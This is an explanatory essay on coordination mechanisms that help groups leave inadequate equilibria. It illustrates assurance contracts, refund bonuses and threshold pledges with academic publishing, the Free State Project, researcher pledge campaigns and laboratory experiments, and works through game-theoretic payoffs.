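# Coordination mechanisms for escaping inadequate equilibria

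## Why groups stay in outcomes they would all leave

An inadequate equilibrium is a stable situation that is worse than another the same people could reach, but that none of them would gain by leaving alone. A coordination mechanism is an arrangement that helps them change course together. Examples include pledges that take effect only once enough people have signed, markets whose prices forecast the result of a decision, and laws that set a common date for a switch. The term "inadequate equilibrium" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book on why competent people so often sustain bad institutions, but the underlying ideas come from game theory and are decades older. More recently, people concerned with AI policy have proposed some of these mechanisms for limiting or slowing AI development.

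### Scholars and costly journals

Academic publishing is a convenient example because researchers openly complain about it. They write articles and referee one another's work without pay, and their universities pay commercial publishers for access. *The Drain of Scientific Publishing* (Beigel, Brockington and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2024 journal revenue of the four dominant publishers at more than $7.1 billion, with profit margins above 30%. One faculty member interviewed for *Big Deal cancellations and scholarly publishing* (2026) complained that society pays four times for the same work, and another said that publishers "create dependency".

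Scholars keep submitting to these journals because of how universities hire. *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood, Allison and colleagues, 2025) traces the habit of judging scholars by their lists of articles to the nineteenth century. After the Second World War, universities hired huge numbers of staff and needed a way to compare them, and research prestige became the main criterion. Some departments put the expectation in writing. Sociology guidelines from the University of Central Florida, quoted in *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan and colleagues, 2019), advise faculty "to publish in the highest-ranked journals possible".

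Hrynaszkiewicz, Novich and colleagues (2026), in *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility*, report that 57% of 485 biologists who had recently served on grant or hiring committees said in 2022 that they judged the credibility of research by journal reputation and impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Most respondents came from the mailing lists of PLOS, an open-access publisher, so the figure may not hold for biologists in general. The economist Theodore Bergstrom (2022), in *To read and be read*, estimates from earlier salary studies that an economist earning $100,000 gains $1,000 to $2,000 a year by placing an article of a given quality in a more prestigious journal, which is probably worth more than $10,000 over a career.

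The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. An author who leaves for a cheap new journal gives up readers and a line on the CV that a committee would recognise. A committee that ignores journal names loses some information about quality, because strong authors send their best work to famous journals. Yudkowsky stresses that both sides sustain the trap, since each is responding sensibly to the other.

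*Free Labor for Costly Journals?* (Bergstrom, 2001) uses a parable to explain why competition had not brought journal prices down, even though anyone can found a journal. Some anarchists meet every year at the same hotel, and each wants to be where the others are. When the hotel raises its price, nearly all of them still come, because a cheaper hotel is no use to anyone if few others go there, and their dislike of central decisions keeps them from agreeing on another. A prestigious journal is like the hotel, since its title has value only because able scholars have published there before. At the time, the ten most-cited commercial journals in economics charged libraries about six times as much per page as the ten most-cited nonprofit ones, and about sixteen times as much per citation, though both used much the same technology.

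The cheaper arrangement can also be stable once people adopt it. In 1999 the entire editorial board of the *Journal of Logic Programming*, an Elsevier title priced at $973, resigned and started a replacement priced at $301. The field's professional association adopted the new journal as its only official one. But an editorial board is small, and its members can talk to each other. A whole discipline is harder to move, as organisers of pledges to leave costly journals have found.

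### The arithmetic of moving together

Scholars who would gladly leave if their colleagues left are in an assurance game, or stag hunt: a game in which cooperating is best if others cooperate and worst if they do not, so both outcomes are stable. The term goes back to Amartya Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*. Suppose that a field could move to a cheap journal run by its own society, with these payoffs for each scholar:

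| | The others move | The others stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Scholar moves** | 10 | 0 |
| **Scholar stays** | 6 | 6 |

Let *p* be one scholar's estimate of the probability that the others will move. Moving is then worth 10*p* on average, and staying is worth 6 for certain. The scholar moves only if 10*p* is at least 6, so *p* must be at least 60%.

A scholar who thinks the others are as likely to move as to stay values moving at 5 and staying at 6, and so stays. If the others reason the same way, they stay too, and next year everyone has more evidence that nobody moves. This can happen even though they would all prefer the other outcome by 4 points. Game theorists, as Wikipedia's *Stag hunt* explains, call the better outcome payoff dominant and the safer one risk dominant. In this game, moving together is payoff dominant, but staying is risk dominant.

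Moving becomes harder as the group grows. The 60% is the required chance that all the others move. If ten colleagues decide independently, and the new journal fails unless all ten come, each must be about 95% likely to move (0.95^10 is roughly 0.6). With a hundred colleagues, the figure is about 99.5%. A real journal can survive some absentees, which lowers the requirement, but a large group still needs far more confidence in each member than a pair does.

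In general, if *T* is the payoff from moving together, *S* from staying and *A* from moving alone, a player moves when *p*, the probability that the others move, is at least (*S* − *A*) / (*T* − *A*). Raising the payoff of a lone mover from 0 to 3 cuts the threshold from 60% to 43%. Raising the joint payoff from 10 to 15 instead cuts it to 40%. So a reformer who cannot make people more confident that others will move may still be able to lower the confidence they need by changing the payoffs.

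### What scholars believe about one another

Some evidence suggests that academics underrate their colleagues' willingness to change where they publish. *Why we publish where we do* (Niles, Schimanski and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 338 faculty members at 55 universities in the United States and Canada. Respondents rated, on a six-point scale, what mattered to them in choosing a journal and what they thought mattered to their peers. Impact factor averaged 4.29 for themselves and 4.77 for peers. They rated reaching the right readers higher for themselves (5.02) than for peers (4.60), and did the same for free public access (3.29 against 2.73).

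The gap is modest, and part of it may be vanity, since people tend to rate their own motives above other people's, as Niles and colleagues acknowledge. The same respondents also ranked prestige second among their own priorities. Still, a scholar who overestimates how much colleagues care about famous journals will set *p* too low, and may stay put for that reason alone.

Sending everyone the survey would help somewhat. Suppose Ana and Ben each read it alone in their offices. Ana now knows that Ben would probably like to leave, but she does not know whether he has read the survey. She therefore cannot tell whether he expects her to leave, and his decision depends on that. They lack common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A thousand private emails with the same text may not create common knowledge, but an announcement in a full lecture hall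 does, because each person there sees the others listening.

### Yudkowsky's three sources of inadequacy

Correct beliefs would not fix everything wrong with journals. Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups, though he admits the grouping is somewhat arbitrary.

One reason groups stay in outcomes they would all leave is that the people who decide are not the people who would benefit from a change. In academic publishing, an author picks the journal and gains the prestige, while the library pays the bill. Beigel and colleagues observe that researchers tend to care little what publishers charge, or feel powerless to affect it.

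Another reason is asymmetric information, where someone knows something a decision-maker needs to know but can't convey it credibly. In the standard example, the seller of a used car knows it is sound but would say so even if it weren't. Buyers therefore discount the claim, and owners of good cars leave the market. A job candidate who insists that an article in an obscure journal is excellent has the same problem with a hiring committee.

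Yudkowsky gives most weight to inferior Nash equilibria, in which a system is broken in several places at once, so no single actor can improve it, although a coordinated move would reach a better, stable state. This cause often occurs together with the other two. The book's main example is a soybean-oil formula that US hospitals kept feeding intravenously to newborns after small trials had linked it to liver damage and death. Researchers stood to gain little fame from a large study confirming the link, people who knew of the danger had no credible way to convince those who did not, and neither the journals nor the universities that might have rewarded such a study could change without the other.

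Much of this argument is a dialogue between an economist, a student and a visitor from a better-run world. When the student suggests that people should just act in unity, the visitor answers that this is hard even in the visitor's world. People have to trust the institution that names the action, and know that others trust it, so that everyone expects the action at the critical time. The visitor's world has two devices for this, "policy prediction markets" and one that has no name in English. The visitor's translating machine renders the second as "timed-collective-action-threshold-conditional-commitment" and then as Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, which people on Earth use "mainly for making video games". A later series of forum posts, *Kickstarter for Coordinated Action*, discussed whether someone should build such a tool for other purposes.

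The dialogue with an imaginary visitor is a fair specification of the two devices, but it isn't evidence that either works. People would learn from the markets which action is worth taking, the threshold would protect each of them from moving alone, and the date would have them move at once.

### What a remedy can change

A remedy can change a group's expectations, payoffs or information, or its members' ability to make binding commitments. The main proposals differ in which of these they change.

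| Tool | What it mainly changes | In the journal case |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract: a pledge that takes effect only if it reaches a stated number of people or sum of money | Power to bind oneself, and with it the risk of moving alone | Nobody leaves until 500 colleagues have signed |
| Refund bonus: an assurance contract that pays the signers a bonus if the drive misses its target | Payoffs | Signers earn a little if the drive fails |
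| Conditional commitment: a promise to act that depends on what specified others do | Power to bind oneself | A department will disregard journal names if five named rivals do |
| Prediction market: a market in contracts that pay according to a future event, so that the price serves as a forecast | Information, and expectations if the price is public | A price shows the chance that the field moves by a given date |
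| Decision market: a pair of markets that forecast an outcome under each option, with refunds of all trades on the option not taken | Information | Prices compare readership under the old journal and the new |
| Focal point: an option people converge on because each expects the others to pick it | Expectations | A learned society names one journal and one date |

These mechanisms change the worked game in different ways. A binding assurance contract removes the payoff of 0. A scholar who signs gets 10 if enough others sign and keeps the 6 if they do not, so signing is at least as good as refusing at any value of *p*. A refund bonus of 1 raises that 6 to 7, which gives even a scholar who expects too few others to sign a reason to do so. A focal point changes only *p* and leaves the payoffs as they were. A prediction market also changes *p*, but it can raise or lower it. A public forecast that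 the field has a 30% chance of moving would give everybody a good reason to stay.

Bergstrom's 2022 paper models identical universities that can either subscribe to a journal or pay to make their own articles free to all. The model has two stable states: either every university subscribes and none pays for open access, or every university pays for open access and none subscribes. No university can change the outcome alone, but the publisher can, because it sets both prices. Suppose reading the journal is worth *R* to each university, and each university produces *N* articles and values open access to each one at *V*. The publisher then earns *R* from each university under subscriptions and *VN* under open access, and picks whichever is larger.

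Now suppose a funder pays to open up a fraction α of all articles, hoping to tip the system. A subscription is then worth only (1 − α)*R*, so the publisher lowers its price to that level and the universities keep subscribing. In this model, no funder that covers less than all research can force the switch while *R* exceeds *VN*. The model leaves out a great deal, including readers outside universities, but it illustrates how, under any scheme that works by changing payoffs, someone who profits from the old equilibrium may be able to change them too.

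### When reassurance is not enough

So far, a scholar whose colleagues have all moved wants to follow them. That stops being true if hiring committees keep rewarding the old journal after most authors have left it. The only number that changes is the payoff for staying while the others move, which rises from 6 to 12 because anyone who stays faces less competition for the journal's pages.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. With the new number, staying is worth 12*p* + 6(1 − *p*) and moving is still worth 10*p*, so staying is better by 6 − 4*p*. Greater confidence in the others reduces this advantage from 6 at *p* = 0 to 2 at *p* = 1, but never eliminates it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such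 a game a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists.

A tool that works by reassurance therefore fails here. If 500 scholars sign a pledge with no penalty and the drive meets its target, each signer is now assured that the others will leave. But each still gets 10 for leaving and 12 for staying, and so stays. A focal point also fails, because knowing where everyone else is going only shows a defector which journal will have space.

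Enforcement can fix this. If a signer loses 3 for breaking the pledge, the payoff from breaking it falls from 12 to 9, and leaving becomes the better choice. But scholars can still refuse to sign. If the contract doesn't need everyone's signature, each scholar would most like the others to sign and to stay out personally. Requiring every member to sign removes this incentive, because one refusal makes the drive fail and leaves the refuser with 6 instead of 10. Getting every signature might be possible with five people but will not be with five thousand.

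It matters, then, which game a group is playing, and people get it wrong in both directions. Writers on shared pasture have often assumed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each herder breaks any agreement that no outside power enforces. *Common property externalities* argues instead that each herder's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. This is closer to Sen's assurance problem, and it means that herders may be able to maintain rules themselves. People also disagree about which game AI developers are playing.

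The journal case may well be both games at once. In the survey by Niles and colleagues, faculty without tenure rated the importance of impact factor at 4.61 on average, compared with 4.18 among tenured faculty. A tenured professor who is tired of the old journals may need only some confidence that colleagues will leave too. A postdoctoral researcher applying to committees that still look for famous journals would do better to stay, even if fully confident that colleagues would leave.

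## Pledges that bind only when enough people join

A tenured professor who would leave a costly journal if colleagues left too needs a way to promise this without risking leaving alone. Academics have mostly tried boycotts, the best known being The Cost of Knowledge, aimed at Elsevier. The University of Virginia Library's *New OA Pledge* (2020) describes these as attempts at the first half of the move, in which scholars agree to stop contributing to the old journals. They still have to agree where to go instead. A boycott also starts at once for those who join, however few they are, whereas an assurance contract binds them only when enough others have signed.

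### From signature to release

Suppose an organiser drafts this pledge: "I will send an article to our society's new journal within two years, provided that 500 scholars in my field sign by 31 December." The organiser collects signatures and checks that each comes from a different person who works in the field. Until the deadline, the signers go on publishing as before. If only 480 have signed by then, none of them is bound. If at least 500 have signed, the organiser announces that the pledge is in force, and the two years begin.

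In the journal game, this spares signers the lone mover's payoff of 0, as long as the other signers keep their word.

In *Gaining Assurances*, the legal scholar Julia Lee (2012) works through a commercial example, Groupon, which sells discount vouchers on condition that enough people buy them. Suppose a voucher costs $10, is worth $40, and needs two buyers. If the site kept the money when a deal failed, a customer would gain $30 if the other person bought and lose $10 if not. The expected gain in dollars would be 40*p* − 10, where *p* is the chance that the other person buys, so buying would make sense only if *p* were above 25%. Groupon charges nobody until the deal reaches its minimum, so a customer loses nothing if it fails.

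The guarantee matters more when people have more to lose by acting alone. Lee's other example is an unknown car company that must raise $100 million to start production. An investor who stands to gain 20 or lose 100 needs to be 83% confident that enough others will invest. Some share offerings therefore refund everyone unless the company sells a minimum number of shares.

Lee also points out that signatures reveal how many people want to move. A leader or an announcement may be enough when everyone already knows that the group wants to move. If people don't know how many others are interested, a threshold drive lets them find out without committing to a move that too few others join.

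### Why people may still not sign

With the guarantee in place, Lee considers buying the voucher "the clear choice". It is a little less clear than that. If the other customer doesn't buy, a buyer gets 0 and a non-buyer also gets 0, so neither has a reason to change. Nobody signing remains a Nash equilibrium. A scholar who expects the drive to fail loses nothing by signing but gains nothing either, and may not bother with the form. (Bonuses for the signers of failed drives are meant to break this tie.)

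*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) gives a reason to expect better outcomes. It models funding for a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they paid for it. In the model, everyone knows how much everyone else values the good. Each person offers any sum they like, and the organiser provides the good if the offers cover its cost and returns the money if they don't.

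Two neighbours each value a footbridge at 60, and it costs 100 to build. Both offering nothing is a Nash equilibrium, because neither would pay 100 alone. Neither would sensibly offer more than 60, so both can see that an offer below 40 can never be enough. An offer between 40 and 60 costs nothing if the bridge isn't built and may bring a gain if it is. Neighbours who reason this way end up making offers that add up to exactly 100, and the bridge gets built.

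The result depends on that extra reasoning, which game theorists call a refinement of Nash equilibrium. Bagnoli and Lipman use one called undominated perfect equilibrium. It rules out any choice if another would do at least as well in every case and better in some, and it requires each player's choice to still be best if the others occasionally make mistakes. The remaining outcomes are those in the core, meaning that no group could do better by breaking away and making its own arrangement.

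In the footbridge example both neighbours are decisive, since the bridge fails if either offers any less. But when a drive needs 500 signatures from a field of several thousand, a scholar can hope that 500 others will sign. Suppose, as in the prisoner's dilemma version of the journal game, that someone who stays while the others move gets 12. Let *q* be the chance that exactly 499 others sign, and *r* the chance that 500 or more do. Signing raises the scholar's payoff from 6 to 10 in the first case and lowers it from 12 to 10 in the second. It is worthwhile only if 4*q* is greater than 2*r*, so *q* must be more than half of *r*. A scholar who puts *q* at 1% and *r* at 40% will stay out, and if enough colleagues make the same estimate, the drive fails.

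Experiments by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues, which Lee reviews, suggest that people do think like this. When people could benefit without paying, a money-back guarantee was not effective at getting them to contribute. Many assumed that the guarantee would make others more willing to pay, so their own money wouldn't be needed. A rule that forced everyone to contribute once enough people had done so worked far better. Some labour unions use such a rule. If a majority votes for the union, those who voted against it must pay dues too. Groupon doesn't have this problem because only people who buy the voucher get the discount.

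### Money can wait in escrow

An organiser seeking pledges of money can collect the payment, or permission to take it, before anyone knows whether the drive will succeed. Under the US securities rules that Lee describes, sellers of conditional share offerings must hold investors' money in escrow, a separate account, until the condition is settled, and refund it promptly if the offering fails. Collecting the money or permission in advance means that pledges can be fulfilled almost as soon as the drive reaches its threshold.

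Conditional pledge drives often succeed. In *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (2014), Ethan Mollick studied more than 48,500 mostly small projects on Kickstarter, which collects pledges only if a project reaches its target. A little under half reached it. Larger groups have also succeeded. In 2007 the website MyFootballClub set out to find 50,000 people to buy an English football club together, and in January 2008 its members voted to buy 75% of Ebbsfleet United.

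Backers still depend on whoever receives the money. Mollick found that most project founders seemed to meet their obligations, though over 75% delivered later than promised. The platform can fail too. Lee says that Fundable, an early crowdfunding site, was slow to pass on money after drives met their targets, including a well-known author's drive to buy a computer. After bad publicity, the company dissolved in 2009.

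Some journal publishers also use thresholds to raise money. In November 2024, Taylor & Francis announced a pilot in which two journals would become free to read if institutions together provided enough funding. Both met their targets for 2025. This was easier than the problem the 500 scholars face, because no author had to give up a familiar journal.

An organiser could ask scholars for a deposit, since their future articles can't be held in escrow. Suppose people who promise to attend a protest each put down $100 and get it back when someone scans their code at the event. Each would then lose $100 by not turning up. But the deposit also gives hesitant people a reason not to sign, and they have to trust the organisers with the money. The action pledges below relied on people's word.

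### Twenty thousand libertarians and New Hampshire

The largest of these pledges began in 2001, when Jason Sorens, then a graduate student at Yale, proposed that libertarians move to one small American state, where together they could win elections. Members of the resulting Free State Project promised to move within five years of the 20,000th signature. By October 2003 the project had 5,000 members, who chose New Hampshire over nine other states. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Libertarian Group Targets New Hampshire* (2003), the leaders hoped to reach 20,000 by 2005.

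The pledge did not take effect until 3 February 2016. Motherboard (2016) reported that over 2,000 people had already moved by then. The other signers had until February 2021 to move.

Most of the signers who still had a promise to keep don't seem to have moved. *The Next Generation's Fight Over New Hampshire's Libertarian Project* (Morrison, 2026) gives an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 movers since 2001. Subtracting the early movers leaves 4,000 to 8,000 moves after the trigger. Even if all of these people were signers, they would make up only 22% to 44% of the roughly 18,000 with a promise left to keep, and some may have moved after the deadline. The project's director, quoted by InDepthNH (2025), put the number of transplants living in the state at 3,000 to 7,000 but admitted that exact figures are hard to calculate.

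Reason's *Free State Update* reported that 1,000 people in a smaller drive within the project, called the "First 1000", agreed to move within two years whether or not the main pledge reached 20,000. The Free State Project credits this campaign with over 400 movers. If all of them had signed this pledge, about 40% of signers kept their word, which is near the top of the range for the main pledge. Those volunteers were probably keener than the average member, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the threshold, but it gives no sign that having 19,999 others move too made people more likely to go.

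The project did gain influence in New Hampshire, whose House of Representatives has 400 members who each represent only about 3,300 people. About 18 of the early movers held seats there in 2016. Jason Osborne, now the House majority leader and closely linked to the movement, moved from Ohio in 2010, six years before the trigger. Winning some power seems to have required far fewer than 20,000 people, so those who waited for the full number apparently waited longer than they needed to. The project's current pledge, *Declare Your Intent*, has no threshold or deadline.

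### Threshold pledges among researchers

Free Our Knowledge, a volunteer project run by researchers, has tried using assurance contracts to change academic habits. One of its campaigns promoted preregistration, which means recording a study's hypotheses and methods before collecting or analysing the data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Take the Preregistration Pledge with Project Free Our Knowledge*, signers would preregister one study within two years once 100 people in their field had made the same promise, and would have no obligation if the campaign fell short.

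Free Our Knowledge's *Preregistration Pledge* (2020) stalled even though it was a small request. In September 2021, an organiser reported in the pledge's discussion thread that psychology had about 70 signatures and other fields had fewer. One signer said they already preregistered everything and doubted that this pledge needed a condition. The organiser had begun to wonder too, and considered asking signers whether they would go ahead without the threshold. For people who would act anyway, a threshold only causes delay. Their signatures may reassure more nervous colleagues, but they don't add new preregistrations.

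A later campaign asked cognitive scientists to pledge that, once 500 of them had signed, they would each publish one article within five years in a "diamond" journal, which charges neither readers nor authors. The organiser, Mihaela Cimpean, said in June 2024 that 138 had signed (Trentacosti, 2024, *Pledging to sustainable open access in the field of cognitive sciences*). Some researchers Cimpean had approached also wanted universities to change how they evaluate staff. Others thought collective action was pointless without a radical change of policy.

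In *Free Our Knowledge*, a 2024 funding application, Kemp, one of the organisers, put the chance of reaching 500 signatures within a year at about 50%, or 80% with $10,000 to pay a part-time assistant. The application raised nothing. Kemp also suggested that it would be "a great milestone" if 20% of signers had an article accepted after a year. This is a modest target for a pledge meant to assure scholars that they won't be moving alone, though signers would have four more years to comply. Neither campaign had triggered by these dates, so it was not yet known whether signers would comply.

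CollAction, a Dutch site, offers similar pledges to the general public. One of its campaigns, Slow Fashion Season, asked people to buy no new clothes for three months. Its organisers have to take participants' word that they complied, whereas organisers of the academic campaigns can look up an article or ask for a link to a preregistration.

### Names, counts and thresholds

Free Our Knowledge normally keeps signers anonymous until a pledge triggers, then publishes their names. Anonymity protects people who could suffer for signing a pledge that never triggers. Cimpean's *Collective Action In Science Diamond* explains that the threshold is meant to keep signers from looking less competitive than colleagues who publish in prestigious journals. Publishing the names is the diamond pledge's only means of enforcement.

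But secrecy also makes the list less persuasive. A postdoctoral researcher would want to know whether any of those 138 people sit on hiring committees. An organiser could publish the number of signers at each career stage, which would partly answer that question without exposing anyone.

A running total has mixed effects too. Groupon lets customers watch the number of buyers rise, which Lee thinks eases their worry about whether others will join. When a drive is close to its target, the next person can see from the total that their signature matters. But if the total has been stuck at 70 for months, people can see that the drive will probably fail, and if it climbs quickly, they may be tempted to leave the rest to others.

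Signatures also become less reliable over time, as people change jobs or lose interest. Free Our Knowledge lets signers withdraw before a pledge takes effect, so that it doesn't bind everyone else by counting people who no longer intend to keep it.

The hardest choice is the threshold, because nobody knows in advance how many people are enough. Cimpean chose 500 as a minimal critical mass for cognitive science, explaining that the pledge never activates if the number is too high and researchers won't sign if it is too low. Organisers also need to allow for broken promises. If a new journal needs 300 authors and 60% of signers are expected to comply, the threshold should be 500. If only 35% are expected to comply, the middle of the range for New Hampshire, it should be nearly 860.

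Organisers can avoid choosing a single number by letting each signer choose one. *An open code pledge for the neuroscience community* (2023) describes a Free Our Knowledge campaign of this kind, in which neuroscientists promise to share their research code once support reaches a level they have set themselves. Suppose 350 people sign such a pledge:

| Total support a signer requires | People who chose this level | People willing to act at this level |
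|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 100 | 150 |
| 400 | 200 | 350 |

The first 50 people can start because they required only 50 participants. The next 100 can then join because they bring the total to the 150 they required. The last 200 keep waiting because they would bring the total to only 350, short of the 400 they required. The pledge gets 150 people to act, whereas a single threshold of 400 would have gotten none. But if one member of the middle group withdraws, the total reaches only 149, and the pledge binds just the first 50.

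## Paying signers when a pledge drive fails

The economist Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed paying signers if a drive fails, so that people have a reason to sign even when they expect it to fail. If too few people sign, the organiser returns any money and pays each signer a bonus. Tabarrok first called this a dominant assurance contract and more recently a refund bonus.

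### Why signing becomes the better choice

Suppose that *N* people each value a project at *V*. The organiser asks each of them to pay *S*, which is less than *V*, and will go ahead only if all *N* sign. If anyone refuses, the organiser pays a bonus of *F* to each person who signed. One person's payoffs are then:

| | Everyone else signs | Someone else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | *V* − *S* | *F* |
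| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |

Refusing earns nothing even when everyone else signs, because a single refusal stops the project. Signing earns more in both columns, so it is the dominant choice, the one a person should make whatever they expect the others to do. In a plain assurance contract, *F* is zero, so signing and refusing earn the same in the second column.

Two neighbours each value a footbridge at 60, and the bridge costs 100. An organiser asks each for 52 and promises a bonus of 5 if the other refuses. Signing earns 8 if the other signs and 5 if not, so both sign. The organiser collects 104, builds the bridge, keeps 4 and never pays a bonus. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay all bank depositors in full, which can prevent a bank run and so never cost anything.

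In this model the bonus can be tiny, as long as it outweighs the effort of signing. The organiser could charge each neighbour almost 60 and keep nearly all of the gain. Tabarrok expects rival organisers to push the price down towards 50, the cost per person.

### When some people can stay out

Free-riding returns when the project can go ahead without everyone signing. Suppose a third neighbour moves in who also values the bridge at 60, and the organiser still needs only two signatures at 52 each.

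| Of the other two neighbours | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither signs | 5 | 0 |
| One signs | 8 | 0 |
| Both sign | 8 | 60 |

The bonus still helps. It makes the outcome in which nobody signs unstable, since any of the three could then sign and collect 5. If exactly two sign, nobody wants to change their choice, and the organiser builds the bridge. But each neighbour would like to be the one who stays out. If they can't talk and all three sign with the same probability, the only stable probability is one third, and at least two of them sign 26% of the time. Without the bonus, the same calculation gives a 14% chance that at least two sign, and nobody signing is also stable.

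If the organiser could put a gate on the bridge and give keys only to signers, refusing would earn 0 in every row, and signing would again be dominant.

A bonus also becomes less effective as people grow more optimistic about the drive. The scholar who stayed out of a plain drive for 500 signatures saw a 1% chance of being decisive and a 40% chance that the drive would succeed anyway. A bonus of about 1.3 would persuade the scholar to sign, because the scholar has a 59% chance of collecting it. If the bonus works on everybody and the 40% rises to 90%, the scholar needs a bonus of nearly 20, twice the payoff from moving together.

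Property developers face a similar problem when they need several owners to sell and those who hold out may get more. Tabarrok's blog post *Breaking Ground* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) summarises an experiment he ran on this problem with Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. Owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others did. In the second half of the sessions, the bonus raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups with the bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without it.

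### What the organiser can earn or lose

An organiser rarely knows what a project is worth to each person. Tabarrok's second model therefore assumes that people know only their own value and the range that everyone's values fall in. Each person signs if their value is above a cutoff that depends on the price, the bonus and the threshold.

In the main example, each person's value for the project is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the project costs nothing to produce. The organiser earns most by requiring about half the people to sign and offering a bonus roughly equal to the price. The cutoff is then one half, and the drive succeeds only about half the time, even though the project is free and would leave nobody worse off.

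This is risky for the organiser, because a single signature can decide whether they collect money or pay it out. Suppose there are 101 people, the threshold is 51 and the price is 0.50. The corresponding bonus is also 0.50. If 51 people sign, the organiser collects 25.50, but if only 50 sign, the organiser pays out 25.

The organiser's average profit is only about 2, and it grows slowly with the size of the group. A person whose value is exactly one half is undecided about signing. Signing changes whether they get the project only if theirs is the deciding signature, so they will pay on average at most one half times the chance of being decisive. This average counts both the price they pay in successful drives and the bonus they receive in failed ones. All signers face the same price and bonus, so each pays this amount on average. With about *N*/2 signers, the organiser can expect *N*/4 times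 the chance that one signature decides the outcome.

That chance is roughly 0.8/√*N*, for the same reason that a tied vote is less likely in a large electorate. The organiser's expected takings are therefore about 0.2√*N*:

| People | Chance that one signature decides | Expected takings after bonuses | Average total value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 2 | 50 |
| 400 | 4% | 4 | 200 |
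| 10,000 | 0.8% | 20 | 5,000 |

Tabarrok's paper gives the profit in this example as proportional to *N*/2, which leaves out the shrinking chance of being decisive. This omission matters a great deal for large groups. With 10,000 people, a project that cost more than 40 would lose money on average at these settings, even though its total value to them would be about 5,000.

The square-root result depends on the possibility that some people hardly value the project at all. If the organiser knows that everyone values it at 1 or more, they can set the price just below 1, require everyone to sign, and raise nearly 1 per person, however large the group. A narrower range of values also raises takings. In another of Tabarrok's examples, 100 people's values cluster closely around one half, and the organiser does best by requiring all 100 signatures, which gives expected takings of about 22 instead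 of 2. An organiser who can exclude people who don't pay doesn't need a pledge drive. Offering entry at 0.50 to a group of 10,000 with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would bring in about 2,500.

In August 2026 Tabarrok published a guide to the theory and experiments on refund bonuses, which Marginal Revolution introduced in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*. The guide presents refund bonuses as a challenge to Paul Samuelson, who concluded in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could provide the best level of public goods, because each person gains by understating what a good is worth to them. The two neighbours escape this problem only because the organiser already knows that each values the bridge at 60. Tabarrok's 1998 paper deliberately focused on getting people to contribute and set aside how to find out what they want. In a large group whose values are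 unknown, the problem of finding out what people want returns, and most of the money is lost.

### Bonuses in the laboratory

*The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) adapted the idea to drives in which people choose how much to give, by making the bonus a percentage of each contribution. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reported the first laboratory test, in which people responded to the bonuses broadly as the theory predicted, but with systematic deviations. *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets* (Li, Liu and Swallow, 2021) found no strong sign in these results that the bonus generally did better than a plain refund.

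Later experiments let people watch the total rise and add to their contributions, as on a crowdfunding site, and the bonuses did better. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) put students in groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student had a private value for the project between 20 and 100. A second project was always open at the same time. In the baseline, students got their money back if a drive failed. The other drives added a 20% bonus to the refund, either on all contributions or only on those made in the first minute. Some of the data came from an experiment Cason and Zubrickas reported in 2019.

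| | Drives that reached the target | Average shortfall in failed drives | Average bonus cost per drive | Organiser's average return if the project costs 273 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 | none | 15.4 |
| Bonus at any time | 60.5% | 29 | 21.4 | 3.1 |
| Bonus in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 12.8 | 16.4 |

The two kinds of bonus did not differ in success by a statistically significant amount, but the early bonus cost much less. When students could earn a bonus at any time, many waited until the last seconds, and some drives failed because too little money arrived in time. Under the plain refund, drives that started slowly usually failed, because students who saw little money come in early were less likely to give later.

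Cason and colleagues argue that bonuses can pay for themselves, and the early bonus roughly did so here. The organiser's return was 16.4 with the early bonus and 15.4 without a bonus, a difference well within the margin of error. If the project cost only 250, the organiser earned 31.8 with the early bonus and 25.4 without one. Conditions were favourable, though, because every project was worth at least 469 to its group, far more than the target. A fundraiser with a less popular project would pay bonuses more often.

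The size of the bonus also mattered. An early bonus of 10% brought the success rate to only 49%. A flat bonus of 6 for anyone who gave at least 30 brought it to 63%, about the same as the 20% bonus available at any time.

### Hayfields and bobolinks

In New England, bobolinks nest in hayfields at about the time farmers want to mow. In *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, an early draft of the study by Li and colleagues, Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) ask whether bonuses could help residents pay farmers to delay mowing.

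The laboratory experiment had over 200 students in groups of five to seven. Each group could fund up to six units of a public good, representing several hayfields, at a cost of 10 per person per unit. The first unit was worth 20 to a student on average, and each further unit was worth less. The baseline again offered only a refund. In the most successful version, a student who offered at least 14 towards one of the first three units received 14 if that unit was the first to fall short.

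| | Refund only | Payment of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| First unit funded | 80% | 95% |
| Second unit funded | 53% | 77% |
| Third unit funded | 13% | 45% |

Part of the effect may have come from giving people a number to settle on. When the payment was 14, about 35% of all offers were exactly 14. The organiser did worse with every version of the payment than without one, and only the payment of 14 avoided a loss. The participants gained more than the organiser gave up, but an organiser would still need some way to recover the money.

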